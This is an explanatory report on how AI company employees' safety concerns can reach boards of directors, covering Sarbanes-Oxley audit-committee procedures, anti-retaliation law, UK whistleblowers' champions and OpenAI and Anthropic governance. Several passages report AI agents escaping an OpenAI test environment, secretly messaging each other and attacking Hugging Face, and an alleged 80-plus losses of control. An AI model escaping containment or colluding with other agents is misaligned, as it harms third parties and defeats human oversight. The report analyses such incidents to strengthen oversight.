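# Legal and voluntary routes for employee safety concerns to reach AI company boards

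## What a board is and how a staff concern can get to it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems employ people to look for dangers in them, and other staff come across dangers in their ordinary work. An employee who thinks something is unsafe can tell a manager. The board of directors can overrule that manager but may never hear of the concern. Several sets of rules address this gap. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a board committee responsible for certain complaints at listed companies. UK financial regulators require large banks and insurers to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a director from outside management. Delaware courts hold directors to a duty of oversight, and California's SB 53 requires AI developers to run a reporting channel. The developers also have their own policies. These routes differ in who may report, what they may report, who reads the report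 first, and whether anyone has to tell the directors.

### What directors can do and how they learn of things

A board of directors is a small group, usually elected by shareholders, with final authority over a company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the board manages the business or directs others who manage it. In practice, a board appoints a chief executive and leaves daily decisions to that person. It can still step in, for example by replacing the chief executive, hiring outside lawyers to investigate a problem, or delaying or forbidding a product launch. Managers have some of these powers, but only over the people below them. A head of safety may be able to hold back a model under company procedure, but a chief executive who disagrees can change the procedure or replace the head of safety.

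Directors hold these powers jointly. The board decides by vote, and a single director cannot give orders to staff. If an employee takes a concern to one director, that director can ask questions, request documents and put the matter on the board's agenda, but cannot decide alone to stop the activity in question.

Boards delegate part of their work to committees of a few directors. Each committee covers one subject and sometimes has the power to decide on it. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the auditors and often compliance, and in US-listed companies all its members must be independent. A non-executive director is a board member outside the company's management. Independence is a stricter test, because a non-executive director can still have a business interest in the company. For example, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin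 Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, had joined its boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that both men's companies are OpenAI customers, significant enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

Non-executive directors have other jobs, meet a limited number of times a year and mostly read what management has prepared for them. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that its safety committee would become an independent body, it wrote that the committee would "be briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations for major model releases" (The Verge Today, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*). The full board would receive "periodic briefings". The committee therefore gets most of its information from the people it supervises, and staff reports are one of its few other sources.

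Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much can happen below board level. In July, several hundred AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". As of September, it was not publicly known whether OpenAI's safety committee had heard about earlier containment failures. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing, a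 claim no court has tested. If the number is roughly right, someone has to choose which of these events part-time directors see, and that person will usually be a manager.

### Who sits above management at each developer

OpenAI has two boards, one for its business and one for the nonprofit that controls it. The business, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which also lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, among the Foundation's directors.

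The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions, belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed models at other times. The limits of its power are less clear because, as the coalition Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". An employee therefore cannot know in advance which concerns the committee would consider part of its job. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has staff.

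The two boards consist largely of the same people. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can judge a technical report himself, which matters for a body that relies on briefings. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The terms on which the Attorneys General of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025 also require an Audit & Risk committee on the company's board, so a staff report about a skipped safety test, for example, could plausibly belong to either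 committee.

Anthropic has one board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October application to sell shares to the public, states that the Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who form a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board, so an employee who writes to the chair is writing to a member of management. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director.

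Staff at Anthropic could also address a concern to the lead independent director or to the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, as lead independent director, and reports that the committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's safety policy gives the full board a limited role. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must approve a risk report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little a model adds to existing risk. They suggest that Anthropic could also have required the board's approval before deploying models above some level of capability.

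The Trust has less power to act on an urgent concern than its place in the company's structure suggests. It advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. But it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the same filing, so it has to act through the directors it elects. The Trust's majority on the board may also be less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* counts three directors whom the Trust elects alone, three whom other shareholders elect, and a seventh whom the Trust nominates but can install or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,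 a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The share sale had not yet taken place in mid-November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

Other developers are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, oversees it. Meta develops its models in-house, under a board whose chairman, Mark Zuckerberg, is also chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. None of the three has a counterpart to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. Their directors have the same kind of formal powers, but they also oversee advertising, cloud computing or rockets, and an AI researcher's concern has to pass through more layers of management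 to reach them. Meta's directors also have little practical power to replace Zuckerberg as chief executive, because he has enough votes to replace them.

### Five stages, and how a concern gets lost

A concern meant for any of these boards goes through much the same stages: intake, screening, investigation, a report to the board, and a reply to the person who raised it. Some routes merge two stages or leave one out.

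At intake, the concern goes to a manager, a compliance officer, a telephone line run by a contractor, or a director. Intake fails most obviously when the recipient is the person the complaint is about, or works for that person. Less visibly, the employee may not know that a channel exists, or may not be entitled to use it. People may also mention a concern in a meeting, agree that it is odd, and go back to work without reporting it. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May had an observation of this sort, and someone would have had to recognise it as a safety matter before reporting it through any channel.

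Screening is the step at which someone decides whether to investigate a report, pass it further up, or close it. Some screening is unavoidable, since hotlines also attract complaints about pay and parking. But the screener has to judge seriousness from a few paragraphs, often without the technical background, and can misclassify a warning about a model as a personal grievance or an ordinary disagreement between researchers. A screener who reports to the executive in charge of the model's launch has an incentive to do this. A similar problem arises with the advice of 27 June at OpenAI, although that was a decision by incident responders rather than the screening of a complaint. Outsiders know of that advice only because an attack followed. When a screener wrongly closes a report and no disaster follows, the mistake usually goes unnoticed.

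An investigation establishes the facts. In-house lawyers, security staff or an outside firm may conduct it. It can fail because the investigators lack access to the models and logs, because management has defined the question too narrowly, or because they need three months and the launch is in two weeks. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for accounting, where the books will still be there when the investigators finish. Directors can take charge at this stage. OpenAI, for example, has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, though this oversight comes after the harm.

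A board report is what directors are told about staff concerns, either case by case or in a periodic summary. Directors can still miss a serious concern at this stage. If they receive only a quarterly table of the number of reports and the share closed, they learn about the reporting channel but almost nothing about that concern. A full account can arrive after the launch in question, stop at a committee that does not pass it on, or be written by the manager whose decision the employee questioned.

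The reply tells the reporter what happened to the report. This matters because the reporter is often the only person outside the chain of command who knows what the original report contained. A reporter who hears "we investigated and the directors have seen the result" can object if the result leaves out the main point. Without a reply, the reporter cannot tell whether the investigation is slow or has been closed, and has to guess whether to try a director, go to a regulator or give up.

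### Who knows the name, and what the law protects

The author of an anonymous report is unknown even to the recipient, while the recipient of a confidential report knows the author's name and must not pass it on. Anonymity protects the employee better if the recipient can't be trusted, but it makes follow-up harder, because an investigator can ask questions or send a reply only if the channel carries messages both ways. It also offers less protection in a small team. If only five people had access to a test result, a report that quotes it shows that one of them was probably the source. Confidentiality allows a proper conversation but depends on one person's discretion. An employee who claims retaliation will normally have to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report, which is harder if the report was anonymous.

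Internal reporting stays within the company, and a report to a director counts as internal. External reporting goes to a regulator, a prosecutor, a journalist or another outsider, and its risks are very different. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Critics called them whistleblowers. OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was, so outsiders cannot judge whether it concerned a danger or whether anyone had first tried to raise it internally.

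Employees may find it hard to approach even outsiders invited in by the company without the company knowing. OpenAI announced in November that staff of four organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety practices. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but this does little for an employee who wants to keep the conversation from the company.

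Retaliation is harm done to an employee at work because they raised a concern. A ban on retaliation governs how the employer treats the employee, and it usually takes effect afterwards, when the employee complains to an authority or sues. If a ban is the only rule, the employee may keep their job, but a screener can still lawfully close the file without telling any director. A duty to inform the board requires that directors hear of the danger, but without a ban the employee may still face retaliation for reporting it.

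Legislators can ban retaliation without requiring a process for bringing reports to company leaders, and vice versa. According to a summary of frontier AI laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, SB 53 bans retaliation and separately provides such a process for anonymous reports. Illinois, in a law that takes effect in January 2027, amended its Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of the new law. The amendment does not name a recipient. METR reads it as possibly covering disclosure to the press or the public, which would give employees broad protection, but the ban alone does not require anyone to inform a director.

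## Complaint procedures run by the audit committee under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of almost every company listed on a US stock exchange to set up a complaints procedure that employees can use anonymously. The procedure must cover accounting and auditing, but the Act doesn't mention product safety. Most of the large AI developers, or their parent companies, now have listed shares, so their directors must have such a procedure. Whether it helps an employee worried about a model depends on how the company has set it up and what the company has told its investors.

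### Enron and WorldCom

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, wrote an unsigned letter to its chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay, saying she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". A week later she met him to explain why. Two days after that meeting, a lawyer at Enron's regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, advised the company on the risks of dismissing her and pointed out that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Lay had the same firm look into her concerns, although it had worked on some of the deals she was questioning. The firm agreed with Enron not to second-guess the accounting. In October it reported that the facts did not call for a wider investigation, and Enron filed for bankruptcy in December.

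In the spring of 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at the telephone company WorldCom found that the company had booked billions of dollars of everyday network costs as investments, which turned losses into profits. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked Cooper to put off the audit until later in the year. In June she took her concern to Max Bobbitt, the non-executive director who chaired the audit committee. About two weeks later the board dismissed Sullivan, and WorldCom announced that it had misstated its results by about $3.8 billion.

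The two cases are only roughly comparable, because Cooper had ledger entries to show and her job already gave her access to the audit committee, which Watkins lacked. Going to a director also did not save WorldCom, which filed for bankruptcy in July. But once Bobbitt had the evidence, Sullivan could no longer control the investigation as Lay had when he chose the investigators and narrowed their question. President Bush signed the Act nine days after the bankruptcy filing. Section 301 was meant to give every employee access like Cooper's, and section 806 was meant to give them the protection that Watkins had lacked.

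### What Rule 10A-3 requires

Section 301 requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee falls short of certain standards. The SEC did so in 2003 by adopting Rule 10A-3 in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. US companies had to comply by October 2004 at the latest, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees*.

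Paragraph (b)(3) of the rule has two clauses, both of which appear in the *Sample Audit Committee Whistleblower Policy*, a template from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). The first requires the audit committee to establish procedures for the "receipt, retention and treatment" of complaints about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters". The second requires procedures that let employees confidentially and anonymously submit concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters".

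The complaints clause covers complaints that the company receives from anyone, including customers, suppliers and former employees. The anonymity clause covers only employees of the listed company. A contractor who tests models for a developer can therefore complain, but the rule does not entitle them to an anonymous channel.

For "receipt," or intake, the committee has to decide where complaints go, but its members do not have to receive them personally. It is less clear when the company has "received" a complaint. An analyst who mentions odd invoices to a supervisor has arguably told the company, so many company policies require supervisors to forward such comments.

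"Retention" means that the company keeps a record of the complaint, but the rule does not set a period. The record is useful mainly later, when an auditor, a regulator or a shareholder's lawyer wants to know who had the complaint and when. Section 802 of the Act makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation.

"Treatment" has to cover everything else: screening, investigation and any action the company takes as a result. The rule does not require anyone to report any particular complaint to the board or to reply to the person who made it.

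The anonymity clause puts "confidential" and "anonymous" side by side, although a single report cannot be both. In practice companies let the employee choose.

Rule 10A-3 also gives the committee power to hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay for them. This deals directly with what went wrong at Enron, because directors no longer need management's consent or management's law firm to investigate a complaint, although they still have to learn of it first.

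Each company decides who screens the complaints, which ones the committee must see, and how quickly. The SEC deliberately left these choices open, reasoning that a small firm and a multinational need different procedures. A company can therefore comply by sending every complaint to the committee's chair on the day it arrives, or by sending a half-page of totals four times a year.

### How companies fill the gaps

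Most large companies hire a contractor to run a telephone line and a web form. The contractor's staff write down what the caller reports, issue a case number, and pass the report to the company, usually to its compliance or legal department. Callers can later use the number to answer questions and read replies without giving a name, which makes anonymous reports easier to follow up. The contractor does not normally investigate. Intake is therefore independent of management, but people who work for management still screen the reports.

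The people who receive complaints follow sorting rules. Typically, a report goes straight to the chair of the audit committee if it accuses a senior executive or alleges accounting fraud above some sum. Complaints about pay and colleagues go to human resources, and compliance staff handle most of the rest. The committee gets a quarterly summary with the number of reports in each category, the number closed, and perhaps a few lines on the serious ones.

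This sorting works badly for warnings about a dangerous model. The web form may offer categories such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety, so a researcher who believes a test result has been ignored has to pick one of these or choose "other". A dollar threshold does not help the screener judge the report. Companies also usually keep a report from anyone accused in it, but this safeguard depends on the reporter naming someone. An accounting complaint often names someone, such as a finance chief who ordered an entry. A researcher may know only that the launch date has not moved even though the evaluation is unfinished, and the report can then go to the executive who set the date.

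Good sorting rules can also fail when powerful people ignore them. Pari Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* lists ways an investigation can go off course. In one, the chief executive or finance chief orders the compliance officer to end it. In another, the complaint reaches a member of the audit committee, who sends it back to management by forwarding it to the company's general counsel, without realising that the general counsel has a conflict of interest. A director with little time and no staff could easily do the same with a technical complaint about AI, since someone has to explain it and the people who can are mostly employees.

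For financial complaints, other rules make up for some of this. Under section 302 of the Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every quarter that they have told the audit committee and the outside auditors about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or staff with a significant role in the company's controls over financial reporting. Auditing standards also require the outside auditor to ask the committee about tips and complaints on financial reporting, which may lead a committee that has seen none to ask why. The Act has no equivalent for complaints about product safety. Officers do not have to certify that they have told the audit committee about failed evaluations, and the auditor has no duty to ask about them.

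### Delisting, retaliation and the duty on lawyers

The penalty for breaking Rule 10A-3 is delisting from the stock exchange. Exchanges have good reason to avoid imposing it, because delisting would hurt the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect. *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the current text of the rule in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires exchanges to give a company the chance to fix a defect first. A company must also notify its exchange promptly when an executive officer learns of a material failure to comply.

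The duty is to establish procedures, so a company without any would clearly be in breach. If a company has well-drafted procedures but a screener wrongly closes one serious complaint, it is much harder to argue that the company has broken the rule. Neither section 301 nor the rule expressly lets the employee sue over the screener's mistake. Directors who ignored repeated failures of this kind would face greater legal risk from the oversight duty under Delaware law.

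Section 806 bars a listed company, and any subsidiary whose results are in its consolidated accounts, from retaliating against an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law on fraud against shareholders, but is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The report can go to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the company who has authority to investigate misconduct. That last group should include the audit committee and whoever screens complaints for it, so employees who report only inside the company are still protected. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has its own ban on retaliation, with larger awards, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that this ban covers only people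 who have reported to the SEC.

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins is entitled to reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees have to show that their report contributed to the decision against them, but need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. These protections are fairly strong by the standards of US employment law.

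Unlike section 806, section 307 creates a duty to tell directors, but only for lawyers. Under the SEC's rules, a lawyer who represents a company before the SEC, including by advising on documents filed there, must report credible evidence of a material breach of securities law to the company's chief legal officer, who must inquire. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer must take the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably thinks that approaching management would be futile can go straight to the directors.

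An AI researcher could use this duty to raise a safety concern. Suppose a developer's annual report describes a safety test as routine, and the researcher knows that nobody ran it on the latest model. If the researcher tells the lawyer who worked on the report, the lawyer has to consider whether the duty applies, and management then no longer fully controls the matter. The duty covers false accounts and also material breaches of fiduciary duty, including directors or officers neglecting their obligations to the company. But the lawyer acts for the company rather than the researcher, and can decide that the evidence is too weak without telling the researcher. An employment lawyer who handles hotline complaints and never works on SEC filings may not be subject to the duty.

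### When a safety concern is also a securities matter

An employee might learn that a developer released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A report of this alone would not be a complaint about accounting or auditing, so Rule 10A-3 does not require the audit committee to have a procedure for it. Section 806 does not clearly protect the employee from retaliation either, because dangerous conduct is not necessarily fraud.

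The same facts can become an accounting matter if they cost the company money. US accounting rules require a company to record a probable loss from a legal claim if it can estimate the amount, and to disclose a material loss that is reasonably possible. After an event like the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an employee of a listed developer might believe that managers were hiding the extent of the damage from the company's accountants. A complaint about this would clearly fall under the complaints clause, but it would come after the harm.

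A bolder argument is that weak protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a failure of "internal accounting controls". Securities law defines these partly as controls over access to a company's assets, and weights are among a developer's most valuable assets. The SEC tried similar reasoning against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had penetrated, but a federal judge in New York rejected it in 2024. He held that the phrase refers to financial accounting and does not cover cybersecurity in general. On that reading, a complaint about weak security at an AI company is outside the rule unless it also concerns the company's financial accounting.

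The judge did let the SEC proceed with its claim that SolarWinds had misled investors through a description of its security practices on its website. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the description was fraudulent. The ruling still points to the most promising link between safety and securities law, which is that a developer that publishes a false account of its safety practices may be deceiving investors. Section 806 protects an employee who reasonably believes this is happening and reports it.

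In another case, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in 2018 that its risk factors had not changed materially, after staff had found a flaw in the Google+ social network that exposed users' data. An appeals court held in 2021 that shareholders had a plausible case, because a company can mislead by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. AI developers also publish many warnings about hypothetical risks. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that there is "no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). An employee who knew that a serious failure had already happened could ask whether this warning was still accurate.

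A company's promises are harder to base a complaint on than its descriptions of what it does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether a given launch breaks that promise. Courts often treat broad assurances as too vague for investors to rely on, and a promise about the future is generally fraudulent only if the speaker did not mean it at the time. The prospectus is also more guarded than the speech. Mowshowitz reads it as committing Anthropic to outside evaluators but making the rest of its "pacing" depend on the whole industry. A complaint that "we ran no biological test on this model, and the filing says we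 test every model" would be far stronger than one that "we are moving too fast".

The false statement must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would care about it. This should be easier to show at a company that markets itself partly on safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

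Section 806 therefore covers more subjects than section 301. An employee who reports a misleading statement about model testing may be protected from retaliation, but the audit committee has no duty to set up a channel for that report, because the statement concerns neither accounting nor auditing. Many companies voluntarily cover such reports by opening the hotline to any suspected breach of law or company policy. The SEC has also pushed for broader collection of complaints at least once. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges, without admitting them, that included having no procedures for bringing staff complaints about workplace misconduct to the people who prepare its disclosures. By the same logic, a developer that names AI safety as a major business risk would need a way to collect complaints about it. But those complaints would go to the managers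 who write the disclosures, and no director would have to see them.

A qualifying complaint goes to the audit committee, whose members must be able to read financial statements but need not know anything about AI. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a different committee oversees safety. OpenAI's safety committee is part of the Foundation, a separate legal entity from the company that would list its shares. Rule 10A-3 does not require an audit committee to forward a complaint to either safety committee.

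### Which developers must comply in December 2026

Rule 10A-3 applies to companies with listed shares, so when a developer belongs to a larger group, the parent's audit committee is responsible. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

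| Developer | Company with shares on a US exchange | Must comply with Rule 10A-3? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent | Yes |
| Meta | Meta | Yes |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Each company itself | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | No |

Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and that in September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that the company now aims to list in the first half of 2027. That date could slip again, and in late November traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would officially announce a share sale by June 2027 at about 28%.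 Until OpenAI lists, any role its audit committee has in staff concerns comes from the company's own policies and its agreements with the state attorneys general. Section 806 does not yet protect its employees in the ordinary way either. The duty on lawyers begins somewhat earlier than the others, when a company files to sell shares to the public, though a confidential draft probably does not count as such a filing.

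Anthropic's filing describes it as a "controlled company", a Nasdaq category for companies in which one holder or group has most of the voting power over the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), this status excuses Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, which is how Daniela Amodei can sit on that committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, but the SEC's rule gives newly listed companies time to find independent directors for it. One member must be independent at the start, a majority after 90 days, and all of them after a year. Managers or other insiders can therefore hold some seats on the committee until November 2027 at Anthropic and June 2027 at SpaceX. The complaints procedure is required from the start, so an insider could lawfully help to run it for some months.

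Staff outside the United States have weaker protection. A DeepMind researcher in London can probably use Alphabet's hotline, since large corporate groups tend to open theirs to all staff. But US appeals courts have held that section 806 does not apply to people who work abroad, so the researcher would have to rely on UK law if a manager retaliated.

### What the hotline studies measured

The largest body of evidence is the nearly two million reports, made inside more than 1,000 listed US firms, that Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Fox, who interviewed Welch, writes in *Report on Whistleblower Reporting* that the records came from the hotline provider NAVEX Global and covered about 15 years. That averages more than a hundred reports per firm per year. An audit committee could not investigate that many, but its members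 could read a one-line description of each.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compared how actively each firm's staff used the reporting system with the firm's later lawsuits and settlements. Measures of activity included the number of reports and how much information they contained. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average firm and a distinctly active one, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. They conclude that a high number of reports need not mean that a firm has more problems, and can mean that managers are trying to deal with them early.

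The study can support that conclusion, but it does not show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because firms were not randomly assigned to have active or quiet ones. A firm with honest managers may get more reports because staff expect someone to act on them, and fewer lawsuits because there is less to sue over, even if the hotline itself prevents none. This explanation is plausible because the study also found less active use at firms with weaker governance, weaker internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences they measure, but honesty among top managers is hard to measure. The correlation does give boards a reason not to treat a quiet hotline as good news, since a lack of complaints may mean either that the company is well run or that people have stopped reporting.

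They also found less active use at firms that were growing rapidly. By Moran's account, Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, which is far faster growth than most firms in any such sample will have had. An average across 1,000 firms, many of them in retail or manufacturing, can't reliably predict how Anthropic's staff will behave, but the finding gives its directors some reason to check whether people know about the channel and use it. The subject matter of the reports also limits what AI companies can learn from the data. Human resources was the largest category, Fox notes, and a channel that works for complaints about a manager's conduct may not work for a disagreement about what an evaluation result means.

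In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested hotlines by making four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to each of nearly 250 firms. Two of the four concerned financial matters, according to *The Difficulty of Being Good*, an earlier version of the paper. Every firm received the same set of inquiries, so differences in the complaints could not explain differences in the responses. ProMarket reports that about a fifth of the firms had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line or an email address that bounced, which would be around 50 firms. The audit committees of the listed companies among them had presumably approved the procedure and did not know that calls were failing, though a director could repeat this test in an afternoon by calling the number.

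His design provides much less evidence about screening. A researcher's inquiry can show whether anyone answers and how long they take, but not whether a firm would properly investigate a real allegation against one of its executives.

*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested in a laboratory what happens when reports get through but punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, which the paper describes as usual in practice. As the title suggests, adding a reporting system under these conditions could make matters worse. The experiment could isolate the effect of the system, which Stubben and Welch could not, but its setting was artificial and the stakes were small. The paper also warns that a company with a reporting system can look compliant while misconduct remains common. The same applies to AI developers if a hotline reassures directors who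 never ask what came of the reports.

There is little public evidence on what audit committees receive. Stubben and Welch could see how extensively management reviewed reports and how long the reviews took. Soltes could see the company's response to him. Neither source shows how many reports a director read, in what form, or how long after the reporter sent them. Committees do not publish their minutes or the hotline summaries that compliance staff prepare for them, and outsiders mostly learn of them when a lawsuit or government investigation forces a company to hand them over.

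## A named director for whistleblowing in UK banks and insurers

Rule 10A-3 makes a committee responsible for complaints. UK financial regulators go further and require large banks and insurers to make one person, the whistleblowers' champion, responsible for how the firm handles staff concerns. The regulators can fine a bank's champion who neglects the job, or ban them from the industry. The rules come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank of England that supervises whether banks and insurers are financially sound.

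### What a firm must have in place

Most of the rules are in the FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the regulator's handbook. It applies to UK banks, building societies and credit unions with more than £250 million in assets, the largest investment firms, and all but the smaller insurers. UK branches of foreign banks have lighter duties, mainly to tell staff where they can report. Other financial firms may follow the chapter as best practice, but it does not cover AI developers.

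The UK rules cover a much wider range of subjects than the US rule. Anyone, including contractors and former staff, can raise a "reportable concern". The FCA's *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015), the policy statement that introduced the rules, defines this as anything UK employment law would protect as a disclosure in the public interest, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health. The definition also includes breaches of the firm's own policies and conduct likely to harm its reputation or finances. Under a similar definition, an AI researcher could report that colleagues had skipped a test required by the company's safety framework, without having to show that those colleagues had broken a law or misled an investor.

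A firm must be able to handle confidential and anonymous reports, and must take reasonable measures to prevent retaliation by anyone under its control. It must give the reporter feedback where this is "feasible and appropriate". It must also train managers of UK staff, wherever those managers work, and the training should cover how to recognise a report.

The chapter requires "effective assessment and escalation" of concerns where appropriate, but does not specify who inside the firm must receive escalated concerns. In many firms the head of compliance could be the last person to see a report. Both regulators accept that firms need to screen reports. When firms warned in 2015 that trivial complaints would crowd out serious ones, the PRA (2015) changed its guidance to let them redirect customer complaints and personal grievances to other departments. The FCA replied that firms need not investigate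 every report, but should give each one due consideration and record that they had done so. A supervisor can check that record if a closed report later proves correct.

The board must receive a report at least once a year, whereas SB 53 requires quarterly updates from large AI developers. The report covers the "operation and effectiveness" of the whistleblowing system and must not reveal who raised a concern. The FCA leaves the rest to the firm, but the PRA (2018) expects the report to include any employment tribunal case the firm lost to a whistleblower. A table of totals could therefore be enough, and SYSC 18 does not require anyone to tell the directors about a particular concern, however serious. Both regulators can ask for a copy of the report.

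Some rules give the regulators information that does not depend on the board. A firm must promptly tell the FCA when it contests and loses a tribunal case over retaliation against a whistleblower. Firms do not have to report settled cases under this rule, and some respondents to the 2015 consultation warned that firms would settle earlier to avoid reporting. Settlement agreements must state that the worker can still make legally protected disclosures, and firms may not ask workers to declare that they have made no such disclosures. The PRA also bars firms from telling staff to report internally before they approach a regulator.

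### How the champion lost the hands-on tasks

The idea of a champion came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the industry after a series of scandals. In 2013 it recommended making a non-executive director, preferably the chairman, personally responsible for seeing that complaints were "dealt with and escalated appropriately". The FCA and PRA's February 2015 consultation paper, *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers*, proposed specific tasks for the role. The champion would present the annual report to the board, tell the FCA about tribunal cases the firm lost and be open to approaches from worried staff. In a small firm, the champion might also receive reports personally and follow their progress.

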